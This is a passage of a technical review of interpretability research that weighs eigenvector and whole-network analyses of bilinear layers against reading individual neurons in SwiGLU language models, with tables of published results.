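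This explanation is partial at best. The component accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% would have taken 16 components. The probe scored almost perfectly on the outputs of the network's residual blocks, but scores for the bilinear convolutions inside those blocks ranged from 0 to 69%. Much of the information about the cheese therefore seems to have travelled along the connections that bypass these convolutions.

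The researchers also deleted parts of the network and let the agent play. When they kept only the largest eigenvector for each action in the last hidden layer, the agent still solved nearly all mazes, although many other eigenvalues were sizeable. This is good evidence that a short description can capture what matters for behaviour. In another test, keeping two eigenvectors for each convolutional channel restored full performance, but this deletes nothing, because each channel is a single product of two filters and has only two nonzero eigenvalues.

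Oozeer and colleagues found it very hard to interpret the network without data, and the images that most strongly activated an eigenvector tended not to be informative either. This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that one can understand a bilinear model from its weights alone.

### Comparisons with neurons and with other layers

Two comparisons would help decide whether bilinear layers are more or less interpretable. One is between neurons and eigenvectors in the same bilinear model, and the other is between a bilinear model and a matched SwiGLU model on some measure of interpretability. No published study seems to contain either. Researchers have mostly compared bilinear models with others on performance.

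| Study | Bilinear model | Alternative | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 (SwiGLU) | Loss, lower is better |
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 (SwiGLU) | Loss, lower is better |
| Dooms and colleagues, SVHN, three layers | 85.4% | 87.3% (ReLU) | Accuracy |
| Oozeer and colleagues, four games | Similar or better | ReLU agent | Reward |

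These figures suggest that a bilinear model costs little in performance at this scale. They don't tell us whether anyone would understand it better.

Two results come closer to comparing the hidden basis with a description that ignores it. In the backdoor experiment, the coefficients of the function separated the two periods better than the raw weight matrices did (0.24 against 0.15). But the experiment compared the matrices entry by entry, without describing what any hidden unit responded to, so it did not test the approach of someone who studies neurons. Oozeer and colleagues call the basis of individual channels uninformative because each channel has only two nonzero eigenvalues. But a unit that responds to "French and a verb" also has only two, and it is easy to describe.

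The evidence in favour of neurons comes from models that aren't bilinear. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs, but they studied a language model with activation functions. They measured how well a small circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, whereas Pearce and colleagues measured correlations with autoencoder features, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

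Sharkey's remark that bilinear layers had produced no empirical successes is nevertheless out of date, mainly because of a paper he co-authored. The adversarial masks and the backdoor detection are small successes. The body of work is still small, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only "a handful" of recent works that analyse this kind of structure in language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) objects that circuit studies of this kind, including those of bilinear layers, start from a known behaviour and never give a global account of what a model contains. The objection applies to the "not good" circuit, but less to the digit classifiers, where the eigenvectors for the ten outputs cover everything the layer does.

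The "not good" circuit would also be a good place to compare neurons with eigenvectors. If p and n are the readings along its two main eigenvectors, then

0.62p² − 0.66n² ≈ (0.79p + 0.81n)(0.79p − 0.81n).

The right-hand side has the form of a single hidden unit. In the idealised version, one factor is almost purely the sentiment reading and the other almost purely the negation reading. One could therefore check whether any of the layer's 2,048 hidden units has rows in W and V close to these two readings. Pearce and colleagues don't report doing this. If one unit accounts for most of the circuit's output, an analysis of individual neurons could have found the circuit too. If the output comes from hundreds of units, none of which looks like "not" combined with "bad", the eigenvectors reveal structure that isn't visible in individual neurons.

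## Choosing input and output directions, in one layer and across many

An interpreter who ignores the hidden units must still choose axes for the inputs and outputs. The bilinear tensor has one coefficient for each pair of input coordinates and each output coordinate, and in a transformer these are coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights to compensate, the model still computes the same function, but a rotation R turns an interaction matrix Q into RQRᵀ, which generally changes every entry. A large coefficient for x₁₇x₃₀₂, for example, is therefore uninformative until we know what directions 17 and 302 represent.

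This is probably the most serious objection to the weight-based view. In a layer with many outputs, the hidden units are computationally privileged and the residual coordinates are not. Multiplying P into the tensor therefore replaces 2,048 privileged axes with 512 unprivileged ones, which is worthwhile only if there is a good way to find other directions in the residual stream.

The problem is smaller at the two ends of a model, where the axes are pixels, tokens or classes. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* points out that any invertible change of axes between two layers alters the tensors of both layers but not the function of the whole network. The digit classifiers did not have this problem because their single bilinear layer took pixels as input and gave digits as output. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such axes for its input or its output.

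### What eigenvectors leave undecided

Eigenvectors partly solve the problem of choosing directions. They rotate with the residual stream, so they identify the same directions whatever coordinates the weights are stored in. But each set of eigenvectors is computed for a single output direction, which someone has to choose first.

Suppose a layer has the two outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. The eigenvectors for the first output are the two coordinate axes, and those for the second are the diagonals. For an output direction at angle θ between the two, the interaction matrix is

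[[cos θ, sin θ], [sin θ, −cos θ]],

whose eigenvectors lie at the angles θ/2 and θ/2 + 90°. As θ goes through a full circle, every direction in the input plane becomes a leading eigenvector for some output. The layer has no preferred input directions of its own in this case, and an interpreter who picks the wrong output direction gets input directions that are equally wrong.

Pearce and colleagues note that the eigenvectors for one output direction are perpendicular to each other but overlap with those for other directions. They give a formula that rebuilds the whole tensor from the eigenvectors of a complete set of output directions. With 2,048 output features and 512 input dimensions, this formula has up to 1,048,576 terms, while a sum over hidden units has 2,048 terms for the same tensor.

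Because eigenvectors are perpendicular, they can mix features even for a single output. For example, the features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If an output adds their squared readings, its eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The leading eigenvector blends both features equally, and neither feature appears by itself. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues expected this kind of splitting and suggested interpreting eigenvectors together when they are often active together, but identifying those eigenvectors requires data.

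With superposition, it can be impossible to identify the features from the matrix. Suppose an output adds the squared readings of all five features in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. The sum is 2.5(x₁² + x₂²), so any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. A layer that served only two perpendicular features could compute the same function. The five features therefore can't be recovered from this output's weights, and the information about them is in the inputs or in other parts of the network.

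An eigenvector may also respond to several unrelated things, as the one for "swim" did. Pearce and colleagues say that nothing guarantees otherwise, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to limit interpretability most when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying dictionary learning to the tensor, which would allow overlapping directions, but leave this for later work.

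### Output directions that come from data

For the middle layers of language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, and they list the resulting dependence on a dataset as a limitation. One of their tests shows how much this dependence can matter. They trained five autoencoders on the feed-forward outputs of layer 12 in their 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then used 100,000 activations to measure how well the two largest eigenvectors predicted each feature's activation, excluding features that were active fewer than ten times.

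| Relative training time | Mean correlation, two eigenvectors | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The last column measures how much of the model's performance remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The bilinear layer was the same in all five cases, so only the choice of output directions caused the large rise in correlation. The two usual quality measures barely differed between the first autoencoder and the last. The correlation was still rising at the end of the series.

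In the autoencoders with little training, the features fell into two groups, those that a few eigenvectors predicted well and those that they predicted badly. The badly predicted group shrank with more training, which the researchers take as a sign of convergence. If they are right, this would partly help weight-based analysis, because simple interaction matrices could help identify good output directions. An interpreter could prefer the autoencoder whose features the layer computes most simply. But the test covers one layer of one model, and nobody seems to have checked whether the features with simple matrices are also the ones that people find meaningful.

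Using a dictionary of 2,048 autoencoder features at the input as well gives 2,098,176 feature pairs for each output. The interaction matrix has only 131,328 independent coefficients, so these interactions can't vary freely. Many of them result from overlap between features, so a large entry doesn't necessarily mean that the layer makes special use of that pair. A table for all 2,048 output features would have about 4.3 billion entries, roughly 1,400 times the number of weights in the layer.

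Sparsity makes the table usable for one input at a time, since 30 active features form only 465 pairs. These pairs vary with the input, so finding which entries matter in general requires counting how often features occur together. Pearce and colleagues propose studying these statistics. The interactions still come from the weights, but data determine both the features and which part of the table is worth reading.

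### How the description grows with depth

The degree of the polynomial doubles with each bilinear layer in a stack, reaching 4 after two layers, 8 after three and 2ᴸ after L. A polynomial in 512 variables can have about 2.9 billion different terms of degree 4, which is too many to read, and more than 10¹⁷ of degree 8, which is too many even to store.

The workshop paper of Pearce and colleagues describes a way to split the polynomial instead of writing it out. One starts with an output direction, such as the one for the digit 6, and computes the eigenvectors of the last layer. Each of these is a direction in the output of the layer below, so it can serve as an output direction there and has eigenvectors of its own. For two layers this gives

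y = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (vᵢⱼ·x)²)²,

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the second layer, and μᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the first layer for branch i. The result is a tree that reproduces the network exactly. With 512 dimensions it ends in 512² = 262,144 eigenvectors for one output direction, and with a third layer in about 134 million. The researchers doubt that the method will scale without improvements.

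They tried it on a two-layer digit classifier with 300 dimensions. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer, so most of the tree could be ignored. For the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors under the positive branch showed sharp lines specific to a 6 where their eigenvalues were positive, and vague shapes unlike a 6 where they were negative. The negative branch had the opposite arrangement, with sharp lines of other digits and vague shapes like a 6. The researchers hypothesize that an image that only roughly resembles a 6 activates the vague shapes in the negative branch, which lowers the score, while a real 6 also activates the sharp lines in the positive branch, which outweighs this.

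The hypothesis is plausible, but the formula squares the total of each branch. If an image activated only the vague shapes in the positive branch, the total would be strongly negative and its square would raise the score for 6, the opposite of the desired effect. We can't tell from the pictures whether real images do this. So even with only two layers, an interpreter needs to know which eigenvectors are active together.

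### Directions chosen by the whole network

The tree treats every layer separately and keeps branches that may contribute nothing to the final output. Dooms and colleagues instead look for the directions between layers that matter to the function of the whole network. Their networks, which they call χ-nets, consist of bilinear layers between an embedding and an unembedding matrix.

A small example shows why this can differ from analysing layers one at a time. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = 100x₂², and the second layer outputs h₁². If we look only at the first layer's weights, h₂ looks like the main output. But the network's final output doesn't depend on h₂, so an interpreter can drop it.

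The method has three steps:

1. *Orthogonalisation.* Starting at the input, the algorithm rewrites each layer so that its outputs have coefficients of equal size that don't overlap, and moves whatever is left over into the next layer. The function stays the same. Afterwards, the importance of a direction between two layers depends only on what the later layers do with it.
2. *Diagonalisation.* For each connection between layers, the algorithm computes a matrix that records how much each pair of directions contributes to the coefficients of the whole function. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new directions, ranked by their eigenvalues.
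3. *Truncation.* The algorithm removes the lowest-ranked directions. If the part removed at each connection is small enough, a theorem guarantees that the coefficients of the whole network change by at most a chosen fraction.

The running time is proportional to L·h⁴ for L layers of width h. This avoids the exponential growth of the tree, but a network of width 4,096 would still take about 65,000 times as long as one of width 256 with the same number of layers. The guarantee also covers only the coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave bounding the performance loss to future work.

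They applied the method to their three-layer, 256-dimensional classifier of house numbers. The table compares the method with an ordinary singular value decomposition, using a measure of effective dimension that gives little weight to minor directions.

| Connection | Singular value decomposition | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
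| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

These values describe how concentrated the coefficients are, not how many directions the classifier needs. The network could do without 70% of its dimensions, which leaves around 77 per connection if the cuts are spread evenly. Removing about 90% reduced accuracy slightly.

The remaining structure was simple enough to draw, and its leading input directions resembled edge detectors and rough digits. In the first two layers, about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices came from products with the constant input that carries the biases. A product with a constant is linear, so these layers mostly added up patterns, and the multiplication happened mainly in the third layer. The researchers therefore treated the first two layers as linear, traced the main eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, and obtained recognisable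 digits.

This is the best reply so far to the objection about directions. The weights of the whole network determine the axes between layers, and the axes at the input and output are pixels and classes. This is a weak test, though, because a single bilinear layer already reached 83.8% accuracy on this task, compared with 85.4% for three. If accuracy depended more on depth, the early layers might be less linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across layers to make deeper models harder to interpret. The directions at each connection are also perpendicular, so they can blend overlapping features, as eigenvectors do. The method ranks these directions regardless of how often real inputs use them, so the researchers plan to include the dataset in later versions.

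### Quadratic features instead of linear ones

Another response is to replace the linear features of a sparse autoencoder with quadratic ones, as Dooms and Gauderis (2025) do in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Each unit of their autoencoder, called a latent, has the value fⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x), the same form as a hidden unit in a bilinear layer. The autoencoder uses the latents to reconstruct all the products xᵢxⱼ rather than x itself, so it can recover x only up to sign.

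With 1,024 dimensions there are about a million such products for every activation vector. To avoid writing them out during training, the researchers expand the squared error. For an input of length 1 it equals

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + 1, where Kⱼₖ = (lⱼ·lₖ)(rⱼ·rₖ),

so dot products between the latents' own vectors are enough. They trained autoencoders of this kind, with 16,384 latents, on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that uses SwiGLU. A penalty reduced the density of the activations from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error. (On this scale a latent that is active on a single token scores 0 and one that is equally active on all tokens scores 1.)

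The advantage over ordinary autoencoders is that sums of latents remain quadratic functions, which can be written as matrices and split into eigenvectors. Dooms and Gauderis trained a variant that groups latents that work together, combined each group into one quadratic function, and took the three main dimensions of its matrix. When they plotted activations in these dimensions, they found shapes that a single direction can't capture, such as a circle formed by the first digits of years.

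The researchers looked at about 50 groups and report that roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. They selected the most interesting plots but also printed four without selection. One of these four had words such as "world" and "global" on one side and words such as "believe" and "think" on the other, and the researchers saw no deeper connection between them. Quadratic features can evidently be polysemantic too. These features also depend on data, because the autoencoder learns from activations and the researchers needed text to recognise what a plot represented.

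Dooms and Gauderis also measured how much the random starting point of training affects the result, which bears on the dispute about bases. Two autoencoders that differed only in their starting point were over 99% similar when compared as complete functions. Autoencoders with different penalties scored only 0.5 to 0.6 when matched latent by latent, but latents overlap, so even an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8. Even allowing for this, the complete function is much more stable than the individual latents.

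The researchers conclude that the consistency of the whole matters more. Two descriptions in linear algebra need not use the same basis, and here one can rotate and combine latents without leaving the class of quadratic functions. This argument holds for calculations such as measuring similarity, which give the same answer in any basis. It is less convincing for an interpreter who wants to describe the function in words, because the description will refer to particular latents or groups of them, and those differ between runs.

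One could instead choose among exact descriptions by their length. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity, and propose restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function. They derive a condition that guarantees a more compressed model will have more concise explanations that suit people better. A criterion like this wouldn't automatically favour eigenvectors over neurons. For example, the function "French and a verb" is shorter written as a single product than as the difference of two squares given by its eigenvectors. If a hidden unit computes such a product, the shortest description may well be in the hidden basis.

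### Comparing networks without choosing directions

An interpreter can answer some questions, such as whether two networks compute the same thing, without choosing any directions. The similarity measure in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, which detected the backdoor in a one-layer classifier, can also be computed for deep networks without writing out their enormous tensors.

It works from the input upwards. At each layer it keeps a table G of how similar each output of the first network is to each output of the second. At the input, G is the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same coordinates. For a hidden unit with rows w and v in one network and a unit with rows w′ and v′ in the other, the similarity is

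(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′),

where the dot products use the table from the layer below. The second term is there because exchanging w and v makes no difference to a bilinear unit. Multiplying by the two down-projections gives the next table, and the sum of the diagonal of the last one is the dot product of the two networks' coefficients, up to a constant. Dividing by the networks' own sizes turns this into a cosine. The tables never get larger than the layers are wide, whatever the degree of the polynomial.

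The guarantee that a similarity of 1 means the same function, up to a positive factor, requires symmetrising over all the inputs of the polynomial. For a deep network this would mean building the full tensor, so the recursion symmetrises each layer separately, which can give a low similarity to networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and then squares it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Both output x₁²x₂², but the unit x₁x₂ has a similarity of 0 to both x₁² and x₂² by the formula above, so the final score is 0 as well. The measure doesn't depend on the hidden basis within each layer, but it does depend on how a computation is divided between layers, although it was meant to depend on neither. This may matter little when comparing saved copies of the same network, as most of the paper's experiments do.

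One of these experiments followed a single bilinear layer as it learned addition modulo 113. The similarities between saved copies formed three blocks, which correspond to the untrained network, a network that had memorised its training examples, and the final solution. The layer kept changing after its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. Another experiment compared 101 saved copies of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest copies from the rest. There was no known answer to check these periods against.

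The measure doesn't require choosing directions, but it still depends on which inputs are assumed. In one version it equals the average agreement between two networks on inputs drawn from a normal distribution in which all directions are equally likely. The researchers tested how well this predicts agreement on other inputs, using small networks that had to find the second-largest of four numbers. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, because many weights never affected the answer but still counted in the score. Language-model activations don't fill their space evenly either, so the same problem could arise there.

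### Attention and normalisation

All these methods for deep networks need every step to be a polynomial, and a standard transformer breaks this condition in two places. Attention uses a softmax, which contains exponentials and a division. If the attention weights are held at their values for a particular text, the attention layer is linear in the information it moves, so one can trace the computation exactly for that text, but not for all texts at once. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* therefore uses models that replace the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern has degree 2 and the information moved has degree 1, so the attention layer has degree 5. Adding a bilinear layer gives a block of degree 10, and six blocks have degree one million.

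Normalisation usually divides each token's vector x by its root-mean-square size before every layer. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the normalised vector, so its output along any direction is xᵀQx divided by the mean square of x's coordinates. Within one layer, this divisor is the same for every pair of features and every output, so their relative contributions still follow from the weights. The divisor matters across layers, because the layer's output is added to the unnormalised vector in the residual stream, and the balance between the two depends on the size of x, which the weights don't determine.

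The researchers avoid this in different ways. Pearce and colleagues left normalisation out of their one-block language model so that they could add the layer's contribution to that of the residual stream without approximation. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over many training examples, which is fixed after training and can be absorbed into the weights. The attention-only language model divides all of a text's final vectors by one number, computed from the text's first token. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* acknowledges that its requirements exclude most current architectures, and that they would be hard to justify at scale if polynomial models performed worse.

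## Individual hidden units in SwiGLU language models

Exact polynomial methods don't apply to most language models in use, partly because these models apply an activation function to the gate. For such models, the dispute depends on how much that function makes a layer differ from a quadratic one, and on whether individual hidden units are meaningful enough to make up for losing the exact methods.

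### The gates of recent open models

Most recent open-weight models use SwiGLU or a close variant, for reasons that seem unrelated to interpretability. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka says developers moved from GELU to Swish because Swish takes slightly less compute, and he thinks the differences in performance are probably within the margin of error.

Many recent models are also *mixtures of experts*. Each block contains many small feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open models has 128 experts per block and uses four for each token. Its feed-forward layers contain 98% of its 117 billion parameters. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have experts in every block. In the first few blocks, a fixed rule assigns each token in the vocabulary to particular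 experts, so most hidden units there can respond only to their expert's tokens, except for units in shared experts, which process every token.

The gates inside the experts vary. In the table, u is a unit's value reading, w·x, and g is its gate reading, v·x, each including any bias.

| Model | One hidden unit | Limits on the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-MoE | u · Swish₁(g) | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | u · Swish₁(g) | u between −10 and 10, g at most 10 |
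| gpt-oss | (u + 1) · g · sigmoid(1.702g) | u between −7 and 7, g at most 7 |

The first row follows *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a blog post that compares Qwen3-MoE with gpt-oss. The limits in the second row come from *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026), which explains that they suppress extreme values associated with sudden jumps in training loss. In its model card, OpenAI mentions its own changes only in a footnote, which calls the SwiGLU implementation unconventional, "including clamping and a residual connection". Hugging Face's public code contains the constants 1.702 and 7, and the EasyDeL and LLM Compressor libraries show where they enter the formula. Costello and Hsu (2025) single out these changes as a departure from the usual recipe of PaLM, Llama and Qwen. At least one other developer has since adopted the gate, as vLLM's documentation gives a formula of the same form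 for MiniMax M3.

The limits keep a gpt-oss unit between −42 and 56 and a DeepSeek-V4 unit between −100 and 100, whereas a plain SwiGLU or bilinear unit has no bound. When a reading is beyond its limit, the unit stops depending on it, so the unit departs even further from a quadratic function.

Closed laboratories seldom disclose such details. In *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, the commentator boringbot sees no closed-source equivalent to the openness of DeepSeek's report. The gpt-oss models show what OpenAI was willing to use in 2025, but not what its closed models use. Findings about "current models" therefore come from open models.

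### What the gate changes in a unit

Near zero, the sigmoid is approximately ½ + z/4, so

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/4.

Substituting v·x for z and multiplying by the value reading gives the hidden unit:

(w·x) · Swish(v·x) ≈ ½(w·x)(v·x) + ¼(w·x)(v·x)².

The first term is half the output of a bilinear unit with the same two weight vectors. The second term is cubic in the input. Its ratio to the first is z/2, where z is the gate reading, so it adds 5% when z is 0.1 and 50% when z is 1. The approximation becomes inaccurate further from zero, as the last column of this table shows.

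| Gate reading z | Swish(z) | z/2 | z/2 + z²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| −0.1 | −0.0475 | −0.05 | −0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.05 | 0.0525 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 6 |

An exact formula explains the pattern. Since sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2),

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(z/2).

Only the first part changes sign with z. The two parts are nearly equal and add up to almost z when z is large and positive, and they nearly cancel when z is large and negative. A SwiGLU unit thus behaves like a full bilinear unit when its gate reading is high and like half of one when the reading is near zero, and it outputs almost nothing when the reading is very negative. No single quadratic function matches all three cases, so these layers lack the exact table of coefficients that the weight-based argument assumes.

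The gate also removes one source of confusion by distinguishing the two readings, which are interchangeable in a bilinear layer. Suppose the earlier unit has one reading that is 3 for French and −3 for English, and another that is 3 for verbs and −3 for nouns. A bilinear unit gives 9 for both French verbs and English nouns. With the language reading on the gate, a SwiGLU unit gives 8.57 for French verbs and 0.43 for English nouns, which is 20 times weaker. French nouns still give −8.57, because the value side doesn't suppress negative readings. An interpreter who sorts the examples by the sign of the activation therefore gets two fairly clean groups.

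The gpt-oss gate is closer to a ReLU than SiLU is. For an input of −4, it gives −0.004, while SiLU gives −0.07. Adding 1 to the value means that a unit whose value reading is zero passes on its gate activation unchanged, as a neuron in an ordinary layer would. This is the "residual connection" mentioned in the footnote. The experts have learned biases that could supply the same shift, so the extra 1 mainly affects where training starts, apart from its interaction with the limits.

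Swish rarely makes a hidden unit contribute exactly zero, but a mixture-of-experts router routinely does. In the larger gpt-oss model, 124 of the 128 experts in a block don't run for a given token, so about 97% of the block's hidden units contribute nothing. A mixture of bilinear experts would have the same property, so routing can provide part of what critics of bilinear layers want from an activation function.

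### Small circuits of neurons

The best evidence that single units are usable comes from circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared hidden activations with layer outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

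For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributed to the difference between the two verbs' scores. They then tested the units with the largest contributions on 40 new pairs, checking whether the preference between the verbs survived when all other units were set to their average values, and whether it disappeared when only the selected units were.

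With the usual method of estimating contributions, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. A newer method, RelP, closed the gap, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both checks. RelP treats the sigmoid factor in each unit as a constant, fixed at its value for the given input. This makes the layer bilinear when contributions are estimated, although the final checks use the original model. A bilinear function has degree 2, so multiplying each input by its gradient would count the output twice, and RelP therefore halves the gradient. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits made of hidden activations were also far smaller than circuits made of layer outputs.

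The researchers also asked whether the neurons in a circuit have recognisable roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Language models had written these descriptions from texts that activate the neurons. The 23 neurons formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

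Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 had a similar effect across 50 such questions, switching the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's description refers to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. In a separate test with 10,000 addition problems, the researchers found that each possible last digit of the sum had a neuron whose contribution distinguished that digit well from the others.

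These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of strongly activating texts, because they show that the neurons affect the answer in the way their descriptions suggest. But the interventions cover only a few tasks, and the researchers selected the 23 neurons because they were easy to describe. They also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task and at many positions. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

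### Neurons read from their weights

Circuits of this kind require running the model on many inputs. Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, instead classify neurons by the angles between their three weight vectors. The classes depend on whether a neuron writes along a direction that it also reads:

| Output direction p compared with value vector w | p also lies along the gate vector v, in either direction | p does not lie along v |
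|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron, for example, strengthens the input's component along w when the gate also detects something else. The sign of the cosine between p and v carries no information, because reversing both w and p leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

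Gerstner and Schütze applied this scheme to 12 models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GELU on the gate. They counted two vectors as related if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Two random directions in this model's 3,072-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the pattern is not due to chance. In all 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they read, and those in the last layers tended to weaken it.

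The gate and value vectors of most neurons were nearly perpendicular, but in several cases both seemed to detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call *double checking*. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron whose gate and value vectors are both (1, 0) responds strongly throughout the half-plane where x₁ is positive, while one with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a positive response mainly where both coordinates are positive. This depends on the gate's nonlinearity, since a bilinear unit with the same two vectors would respond just as strongly where both coordinates are negative.

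The small negative values of Swish can matter too. One neuron in OLMo-7B normally suppresses the word "again". But when "again" is already a plausible next word, the gate reading can be slightly negative, and the neuron promotes the word instead. Someone who treated Swish as a ReLU would miss this behaviour.

The classification needs no data, but it describes only the geometry of the weight vectors. To interpret individual neurons, Gerstner and Schütze compared these vectors with the model's vocabulary and examined strongly activating examples from 20 million tokens. They acknowledge that their case studies come from the last few layers and may not generalize to less interpretable neurons.

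Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, extend weight-based analysis by splitting each neuron into parts. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a weight vector by the model's unembedding matrix to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. If a few of these numbers are much larger than the rest, the distribution has high kurtosis and the vector probably represents something specific. They checked this on neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

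ROTATE starts with a neuron's gate, value or output vector w and looks for a nearby vector v of the same length by minimising

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance between a high kurtosis and staying close to w. The method then masks the tokens that stand out in v and repeats the search, so that it finds a different vector next time. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each vector and call the results *vocabulary channels*. They tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

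To test whether a channel was faithful, they had a language model write texts that did and didn't match the channel's description, then checked whether the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they showed another language model a text that strongly activated the neuron, along with five descriptions, only one of which came from that neuron, and asked which one explained the activation. The table compares ROTATE with the better of two methods that split neurons using sparse autoencoder features.

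| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: autoencoder | Complete: ROTATE | Complete: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better in every comparison, but its absolute scores are modest. More than half of the channels in Gemma failed the first test. Guessing would score 0.20 on the second test. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise an explanation, it recognised one for only 36–50% of the texts.

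The researchers also removed single channels from output vectors and had the model express each vector in words. The removed channel's tokens became 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel of the same neuron made them slightly more frequent on average. A similar test on gate vectors also separated the channels, but that result partly follows from the method, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel that best matched the layer's input.

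ROTATE's combined channel descriptions described whole neurons better than an established method based on strongly activating texts. For activations ranked 100th to 500th, where that method has less evidence, a judge preferred ROTATE's description in 63–69% of comparisons. ROTATE describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because the gate mostly determines whether a SwiGLU neuron is active and the value determines the sign.

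Avrahamy and colleagues find the channels without running the model, yet every channel belongs to a particular hidden unit, which suggests that one need not choose between reading weights and reading neurons. They cite Pearce and colleagues' eigenvectors as a related decomposition, but ROTATE doesn't need the layer to be quadratic. It treats a neuron's vectors separately and takes its reference axes from the vocabulary, which provides a meaningful basis outside the layer. The descriptions of the channels, however, rely partly on activating texts from a collection of two million tokens. The dependence on the vocabulary is also a limitation, since the method's gains are largest in the middle and late layers, where directions correspond more closely to output tokens.

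### Neurons with several meanings

ROTATE's success gives little support to the view that neurons are natural units, because the method was designed to handle neurons that mix concepts, as Avrahamy and colleagues say most neurons do. The 50 channels per vector don't measure how many meanings a neuron has, since the researchers chose the number of rounds.

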